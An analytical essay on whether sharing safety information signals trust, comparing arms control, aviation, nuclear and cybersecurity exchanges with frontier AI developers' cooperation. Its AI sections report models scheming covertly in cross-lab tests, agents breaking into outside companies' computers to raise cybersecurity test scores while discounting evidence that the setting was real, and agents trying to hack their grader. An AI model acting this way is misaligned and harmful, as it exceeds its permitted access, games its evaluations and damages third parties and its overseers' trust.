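New START suggests that routine exchanges don't produce much trust on their own. The United States and Russia inspected each other for nine years and exchanged more than 20,000 messages, yet relations steadily worsened. Neither side ended the exchange when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The inspections provided good evidence that Russia was observing the limits on its missiles but revealed little about its plans for Ukraine. They didn't need to, because each side wanted them mainly to help plan its own nuclear forces.

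### What is different about AI

Arms control has worked best with large objects that take a long time to build. A submarine must return to port to load more warheads, and increasing the load across the American fleet would take many months, so six-month-old data was still useful. An AI developer can copy a finished model to another data centre without building anything, and may be able to train a much better one within six months. It could also give inspectors one version and run another, and satellite photographs would not reveal the switch.

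Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because outsiders can see them and distinguish them from civilian ships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) emphasise that cooperation over technologies with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Both factors make cooperation over AI harder, because an inspector checking a general-purpose model for one use may see company secrets connected with many others.

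The chips that run AI are easier to count. A large data centre also needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so a rival can often find it. Declarations about chips could therefore work somewhat like those about missile launchers. They would show how much computing power a developer had, but not what it was training or how carefully.

Arms-control data also differs from AI safety research in how the recipient can use it. Learning that the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based launchers did not help American engineers build a better missile. AI safety research is closer to the know-how for preventing nuclear accidents that Americans sometimes offered to Moscow, since the recipient can use it in building its own systems.

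Covers could hide the secret design of warheads under New START because inspectors only needed to count them. An evaluator can similarly report an AI model's test results without revealing how the developer trained it. But if the test measures a dangerous ability, the score itself may be the secret, and the developer can't hide it from a rival that needs to see it.

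## How have competing firms in other dangerous industries shared safety data?

Airlines, nuclear operators and banks tell one another about accidents, faults and security breaches, and use the information to run their own operations more safely. This information is closer to what AI developers share than a count of missile launchers is. Some of these exchanges have lasted for decades, partly because laws, insurers or neutral intermediaries made it easy to share or hard to refuse. A company's participation can therefore greatly improve safety while revealing little about its intentions.

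### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

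The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its power to punish people would make them less likely to trust the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before sharing the lessons.

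The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also grants limited immunity to people who report. The FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, unless it has found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence don't qualify. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name on it and keeps no copy. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

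The FAA treats a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude", but its offer of immunity weakens that inference. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude can avoid a suspension by spending a few minutes on a form, so a careless pilot has as much reason to file one as a conscientious pilot. And because NASA removes the names, readers can't credit an airline for its candour. Immunity and anonymity help the system collect a lot of information, but they also make a report weak evidence of the filer's attitude to safety.

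NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts since 1976. But the number of reports could rise because flying has become more dangerous, because people have become more candid, or because there are more flights. ACSF, a foundation that reviews similar reports from business aviation, concludes that they show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much that risk has changed (ACSF, 2026).

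Airlines began pooling data in 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, holds the data without identifying details. FAA's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing* describes this as a way to encourage broad participation. By September 2020 the programme had data from 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of US airline operations by the FAA's count. As the regulator, the FAA accepted limits on its own use of the data, and in 2021 its safety inspectors still couldn't see national trends that could have helped them oversee airlines.

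### Did sharing make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer. The aviation journalist Learmount, in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counts 41 fatal airline accidents worldwide in 1985 and 11 in 2025. There are about three times as many flights as in 1980, so fatal accidents per flight have fallen by roughly 90%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because 1985 was the worst year on record for deaths.

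Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from sharing. Engines, navigation, cockpit warnings and training all improved over the same period, and the accident figures are worldwide, while NASA's system is American. The causes also overlap, since NASA says its reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit at critical moments and to the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. NASA calls the number of accidents its work has prevented "unknowable".

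Collecting data is not enough to prevent disasters. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board is the independent agency that investigates crashes. Its chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that official data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 4,067 occasions when helicopters on two local routes came within 1,000 feet of aeroplanes, including 348 when they came within 500 feet.

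The NTSB faulted both the FAA and the army for failing to share and analyse data proactively. According to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA did not analyse the danger sufficiently or act in time, and the army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting systems. Decades of reporting had not ensured that anyone would study the warnings about that stretch of the Potomac or be required to act on them.

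### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every nuclear operator in the United States, because it turned the public and regulators against the whole industry. Operators also shared financial liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires all of them to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. Devanney, a blogger critical of the nuclear regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" in which the plants insure each other. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for self-regulation to its recognition that one operator's actions affect all the others.

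In December 1979, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only. A team spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

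INPO also graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One chief executive told Claims Journal (2010) that INPO was "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with.

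Nuclear operators had a financial reason, as well as the embarrassment, to avoid poor grades from INPO. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sometimes acted slowly, and the peer pressure it applied seems to have needed a regulator's backing. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The federal regulator ordered the plant to shut in 1987, and INPO helped force out the company's leaders the following year.

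INPO also shared its findings with that regulator, but only in confidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), a campaign group sued for the release of INPO reports held by the regulator, and INPO said it would stop supplying them if they became public. An appeals court ruled for the regulator in 1992. The public therefore had to rely on others to read the reports, much as outsiders now rely on METR's reading of Anthropic's redacted evidence.

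American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% of the time by 2010. Industry officials credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with the improvement, and Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, also considers its self-regulation a surprising success. But a plant's running time measures reliability more directly than safety, and it improved for other reasons too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), associated changes in the electricity market and plant ownership with a 10% increase in operating performance.

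### Good behaviour in one business and not in another

Inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave operators a lot of information about how well each plant was run. But operators could infer almost nothing about another operator's character from its INPO membership, because no operator could easily leave.

Nuclear operators behaved differently at their coal plants, where they had less to lose from one another's mistakes. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units. The federal environmental agency let electric utilities manage toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal-ash slurry. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors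 and belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A rival that had judged these companies by their openness about reactors would have expected them to take more care with coal than they did.

Joining a voluntary scheme can be a bad sign. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records had reason to join, because membership improved their image and the programme did little at the time to punish members that fell short.

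### Why firms might not report cyberattacks

A company that discovers an attack on its network can help others block it by warning them. Since 1999, American companies in banking, health care and other industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect these warnings and pass them to their members. Members have reasons to withhold warnings, though economists disagree about how strong those reasons are.

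Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled how sharing information affects firms' security spending in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). For example, suppose two firms each need 10 units of security. Each can buy it or learn from the other's experience, which is worth half of what the other spends. If both share, each firm's spending falls from 10 to 6.67, and it gets the remaining 3.33 from its rival.

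If the first firm stops sharing but still receives reports, the second firm learns nothing from it and has to spend 10. This gives the first firm 5 units of free security instead of 3.33, so it spends only 5. Withholding its reports saves it money because the second firm then spends more and shares what it learns. If both firms withhold for this reason, each spends 10 again. The threat of ending the exchange can prevent this if the firms deal with each other repeatedly, notice any silence at once, and value the next period at least a third as much as the current one.

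In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic. In their model, customers respond to better security, and sharing and security spending are strategic complements, meaning that more of one encourages more of the other. Sharing is most valuable in highly competitive industries, where customers see the firms' products as close substitutes. In the earlier model, by contrast, a rival's information mainly lets a firm spend less on its own security, so the two models give opposite predictions about whether firms that join an exchange will cut their security budgets.

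ISACs rarely publish how much each member contributes, but auditors have examined a related exchange that the US government runs. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. In 2024, one company supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants. That company runs a security platform and passes on its customers' data, so the figure is weak evidence of how willing competitors are to share.

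The exchange had depended on a few contributors before. In 2022, a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million warnings left, and the total for the year fell to about 800,000. The pattern fits free-riding, but the auditors also blamed the government for doing too little to recruit participants. The amount of information shared is also a poor measure of its value. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that although participation had grown, the quality of the information had improved little.

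### What happened when legal protection lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share warnings about cyberattacks with one another or with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law shields them from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, and exempts the information from public disclosure laws. The report adds that companies may be less willing to share without these protections.

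Congress has since unintentionally tested that prediction by letting the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The head of security at the health industry's ISAC said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on its members' sharing, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, had not seen "too much change" either, but said the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

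These accounts come from people who run sharing groups. Companies may also have expected Congress to restore their protection. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. Even so, Daniel's distinction is plausible, because a company that has never shared lacks the contracts, contacts and habits of those that already do, and has only its lawyers' advice to go on.

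The law was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress for a ten-year extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

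### When cheaper sharing weakens the signal

Immunity, confidentiality and shared liability all encourage companies to share, but they differ in what they let rivals infer. Suppose a company can warn a rival about a hazard, which lowers the rival's chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the company *L* in shared blame, but the company would gain *G* by taking the rival's customers. The warning is therefore worth 0.02 × (*L* − *G*) to the company, which sends it if that is more than the cost of sending it. Let *G* be 20 for a trustworthy company, and 60 for an exploitative one that would press its advantage while the rival recovered.

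| Loss from a rival's accident, *L* | Value of warning: trustworthy | Value of warning: exploitative | Who warns at a cost of 1 | Who warns at a cost of 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | 0 | Neither | Trustworthy only |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Trustworthy only | Both |
| 150 | 2.6 | 1.8 | Both | Both |

The nuclear operators fit the bottom row, because an accident anywhere was so damaging that even a ruthless operator wanted its rivals to be careful. In the middle row, a law that halves what a company loses by sharing produces more warnings, but the warnings no longer distinguish trustworthy companies from exploitative ones. In the top row, the same law makes warnings informative, because only the trustworthy company starts sharing. A government that protects sharing may therefore strengthen or weaken the signal, depending on how much companies suffer from one another's accidents, but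 in both cases more companies hear about hazards.

### OpenAI's comparison with airlines

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited the airline industry as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) likewise draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power. It warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position.

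The table compares the conditions that helped the other industries with those in AI.

| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear operators | Companies facing cyberattacks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Partly, through fear of flying | Strongly, through regulation and shared liability | Weakly, though attackers reuse their methods | Strongly for a catastrophe, weakly for a lesser failure |
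| A neutral party keeps the data | NASA and MITRE | An institute the operators founded | Industry centres and a government exchange | An industry body whose members are the developers |
| The law protects those who share | Limited immunity for individuals | Confidentiality for reports given to the regulator | Yes, under a law that keeps expiring | Partly, where the cyber law applies |
| Safety data gives rivals little advantage | Yes, for most reports | Yes, since plants mostly served separate regions | Yes, for most warnings | Yes for most incidents, less so for research and tests |

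Lehane's comparison works best for incident data, which gives rivals less of an advantage than safety research or evaluation results do. Similarly, a report that a pilot misheard an altitude doesn't help a rival airline win passengers. Even then, the comparison is imperfect. Airlines buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so a fault that one airline discovers probably affects others. But each AI developer builds its own models, so a lesson about one developer's model may not apply to another's.

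Shared blame is also a less reliable incentive to cooperate in AI. A catastrophe would probably bring strict regulation for every developer, but after a lesser failure, many customers could switch to a rival's model. A developer would then have less reason to help its rivals avoid such failures.

Existing law offers some protection. Daniel thinks the cyber law's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he thinks Congress should update them to include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a better model's outputs. If he is right that legal uncertainty mainly deters newcomers, it matters more for AI developers than for banks that have shared warnings since 1999.

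NASA's system takes reports from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission, whereas Lehane spoke of companies helping each other. An equivalent for AI would let engineers at any laboratory report a near miss to an outside body, so an exploitative developer would find it harder to keep its own incidents secret while reading everyone else's. However, reports would be harder to keep anonymous than they are at NASA, which can hide one pilot among the thousands who report each month. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a rival might recognise the source of a report from its description of the training run.

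Airlines also share safety data knowing that they can't hide a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every fatal airline accident in the United States and publishes its findings. AI developers face no investigator with comparable powers, so a developer has a better chance than an airline of keeping a serious incident secret.

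## What have AI companies shared with each other, and what did it cost them?

No crash investigator can force AI companies to share information, and no mutual insurer can punish them for withholding it. The information they choose to share with one another could therefore reveal more about their intentions than an airline's or a nuclear operator's reports do. Sharing is good evidence of cooperative intent if the sender gave up something that an exploitative company would have kept, rivals could check what they received, and no other motive explains the sharing equally well.

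### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The broadest exchange takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed an agreement to share information about risks unique to the most capable models. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that it had six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

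The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human direction.

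A company gives up very little by reporting a jailbreak to a rival, and the rival can check the report by trying the prompt on its own model. Even an exploitative company would probably forgo the chance to see a rival embarrassed in order to keep receiving warnings about its own products. A company gives up more by reporting a dangerous capability, because it reveals its models' abilities to the companies best placed to speed up in response.

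The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also worked on guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. None of these examples was a warning that a member's own model had become dangerous, which would have been the most costly information to share.

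Participation is voluntary, and the Forum has not published the agreement, the number of reports each member has sent or any penalty for sending none. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or some mostly read what the others send. The members, who have to decide whether to trust each other, presumably know more.

The secrecy also makes the members' sharing slightly better evidence of cooperative intent. A company gets good publicity from belonging to the Forum, but none from a report the public never sees. If one member regularly sent the others findings they could not have obtained elsewhere, that would be better evidence of its intentions than any public statement, though the others would still need to allow for what it received in return.

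Companies outside the Forum get neither the information nor the reassurance. They include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Canadian company Cohere and every Chinese developer. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Sharing with outsiders would be a better test of the members' willingness to take risks, since six companies that have worked together for years already have some reason to expect a fair exchange.

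### Warnings about copying

Three of the members have also used the Forum to protect their own products. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the companies were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor breaks their terms of service by training its own model on theirs. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a fuller version of the article, added that US officials estimate this costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

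An exploitative company would join this exchange as readily as a trustworthy one. A cheap copy of Google's model takes customers from OpenAI as well as from Google. Suppose such a copy would cost OpenAI 2 units in lost sales, and warning Google about suspicious accounts makes a copy 50 percentage points less likely. The warning then saves OpenAI 1 unit on average and costs almost nothing to send, whether OpenAI is exploitative or trustworthy.

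The companies may also have a safety motive. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so attackers can freely misuse an openly released copy. That danger is real, but a company that cared only about profits would have sent the same warnings. The episode is much better evidence that the three companies can run a joint exchange than that any of them would restrain itself for another's benefit.

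### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took the more unusual step of running their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use (OpenAI, 2025). Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

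OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to talk them out of it, and slightly better than o3 did. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered more often and made up more. OpenAI also tested for scheming, or covertly working against instructions. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned before answering.

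Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

The companies lost almost no lead time through the exercise, because customers were already using all six models. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, before the results came out, and its report described how GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses. The main sacrifice was letting a close competitor publish a list of faults. That would hurt an exploitative company about as much as a trustworthy one, so agreeing to the tests revealed little about whether either company was trustworthy.

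Each company's behavior as a tester may have revealed more. An exploitative company could have published its rival's worst results and left out its own. OpenAI published results for both companies' models side by side, including tests on which Claude did better. But both companies knew that they held similar results about each other's models, so even an exploitative one had reason to be fair.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, so neither had to rely on the other's claims. Comparing the models was harder because, as OpenAI warned, each company knew its own systems better than the other's, and small differences in method could affect the results. In one test, OpenAI's staff developed attacks against OpenAI's own models and then replayed them on Claude. Claude may have scored well partly because the attacks weren't designed to exploit its particular weaknesses.

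In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a second round of testing each other's models. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company could have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

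*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage, and describes this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The failure is discouraging because the terms would have exposed little more than the 2025 exercise did. But a third company can't use it to judge either side without knowing which one lost interest.

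The promise about data suggests a possible risk, that a tester with extensive access to a rival's model could train its own model on the answers without the rival easily finding out. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic regarded this practice, known as distillation, as a serious threat when Chinese competitors did it. A neutral tester would remove the risk, which may be one reason the two companies turned to outside evaluators that autumn.

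### Incidents that somebody else already knew about

In the summer of 2026 several companies acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

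Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google that September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

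These admissions embarrassed the companies and invited regulation, but hiding the incidents would have been risky. Suppose admitting an incident does a company 2 units of harm, and being exposed after a cover-up does 6. A company of either type will then admit the incident if the chance of exposure is above one in three. When a model breaks into another organisation, the victim has its own records and may go to the press, so the chance of exposure is probably high enough to make even an exploitative company confess.

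An incident that stayed inside a company would be a better test. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the company would lose 0.6 on average by hiding it, and would be giving up 1.4 if it reported it anyway. Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 had not stayed inside a company. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute was running the test when an Anthropic model attacked a real software project, so Anthropic could not have kept that incident secret.

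Timing also made the later admissions less damaging. Anthropic's first disclosure came after the Hugging Face breach had become news, and its chief executive could describe the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as "less severe". Once one company has admitted to a bad incident, its rivals lose less by admitting to smaller ones, and their silence begins to look suspicious. This process, which Grossman and Milgrom described as unravelling, can lead every company to disclose without showing that any of them is trustworthy.

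The companies had more choice about how to explain what happened. Anthropic could have blamed only the configuration error, but it also concluded that its models had behaved badly, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Victims could see the break-in but not the model's reasoning, so they could not have forced Anthropic to admit this. The admission was also the most useful part of the explanation for rivals, whose own models might reason in the same way.

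A company that expected to sell security products, or to argue for rules that would burden its competitors, might have volunteered the same conclusion. Even so, that conclusion is better evidence than the bare admission. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, later listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation. Until governments close that gap, outsiders will hear mainly about the incidents that have victims.

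### Calls to slow down together

The Hugging Face breach also changed what company leaders were willing to say. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

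On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage.

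Only the first step required Anthropic to give something up immediately. The others depended on agreement, and Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives companies a good reason to support a slowdown, but an exploitative leader would support it too.

Suppose one developer is 5 points ahead of another on some scale of capability, and both improve by 10 points a year. The follower will reach the leader's current level in six months. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 5 points but the follower needs a year to cover it. An equal slowdown would therefore help a leader that cared only about winning and hurt the follower, so a follower's call for one is better evidence of restraint than a leader's.

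OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would be less favorable to a leader. Altman and Brockman suggested a series of limits, and each company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. In the example, the leader would reach a limit 5 points above its present position after six months, and the follower would reach it after a year. If the leader needed more than six months to show adequate safeguards, it would lose its entire lead.

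A leading company that proposed such limits and then observed them would give up something an exploitative company would want to keep. But if rivals refuse the proposal, the company that made it has lost nothing and gained a reputation for responsibility. Altman and Brockman could have made their proposal more convincing by naming a level at which OpenAI would stop for a fixed period, whatever anyone else did. Anthropic's experience with its own pause commitment shows why a company might hesitate to do that.

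### A standards body that the companies would run

Some of the cooperation began in private. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing common standards before Amodei published his essay. Private talks bring no immediate publicity, so it is less likely that the companies were merely responding to the attention his essay attracted.

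The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, with industry providing most of the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

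By late September the companies had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

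FINRA has powers that the new body may lack. American law requires most brokers to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body whose verdict it disliked. No law required nuclear operators to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but their insurer gave them a strong reason to stay. The AI companies had not said what their body could do to a member that broke its rules.

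Competitors outside the talks suspected a different motive. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, but his objection has some merit even if the founders are sincere. Large companies can afford tests that smaller ones can't, so they would lose relatively little from strict standards and might gain customers.

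Helping to found the body is therefore weak evidence of cooperative intent. The companies would provide better evidence by giving it powers that could hurt them, such as letting it publish a failed test without their consent or agreeing in advance to delay any model it rejected. An exploitative company would find those terms much harder to accept than membership of a committee that writes standards.

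### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's objections

OpenAI's proposed limits need a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Mathematically,

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>,

where loss is the quantity that OpenAI had published for its own models. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, and a loss of 1.10 gives a perplexity of about 3.

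Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with his company's figures on 4 December. He offered to collaborate but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit. The first was that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. A developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write software or work through long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily game the measure. A developer near the limit could, for example, choose test text that its model predicts poorly. His third was that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack the system that graded them, so a rule that encouraged more training on graded rewards could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

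These objections are reasonable, but Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. Any measure would suit some companies better than others, and a company that expected the limit to restrict it first would look for faults in the measure. Rivals can judge Kaplan's sincerity partly by whether Anthropic supports a limit based on a better measure that would slow Anthropic just as much.

The figures were a more substantial contribution than the calls for a slowdown. A curve of pretraining results shows how fast a company has been improving, and an accurate one could help rivals decide where to invest. A company that meant to surprise them would prefer to keep it secret. But a company sacrifices nothing by publishing an invented or selective curve, and rivals can't check the curve because they can't calculate the loss of models they have no access to. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm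 that the curve is accurate without publishing anything more about the models.

### What the companies have kept back

The companies may also have safety research that they haven't shared. Outsiders can't count unpublished papers, so the evidence comes mainly from employees and journalists. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers (*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*).

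One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4, and another about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which it feared would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, blocking the first paper protected Google's reputation, while blocking the second may have been an attempt to avoid conflict with OpenAI. DeepMind could have shown good intentions by telling OpenAI about the vulnerabilities privately.

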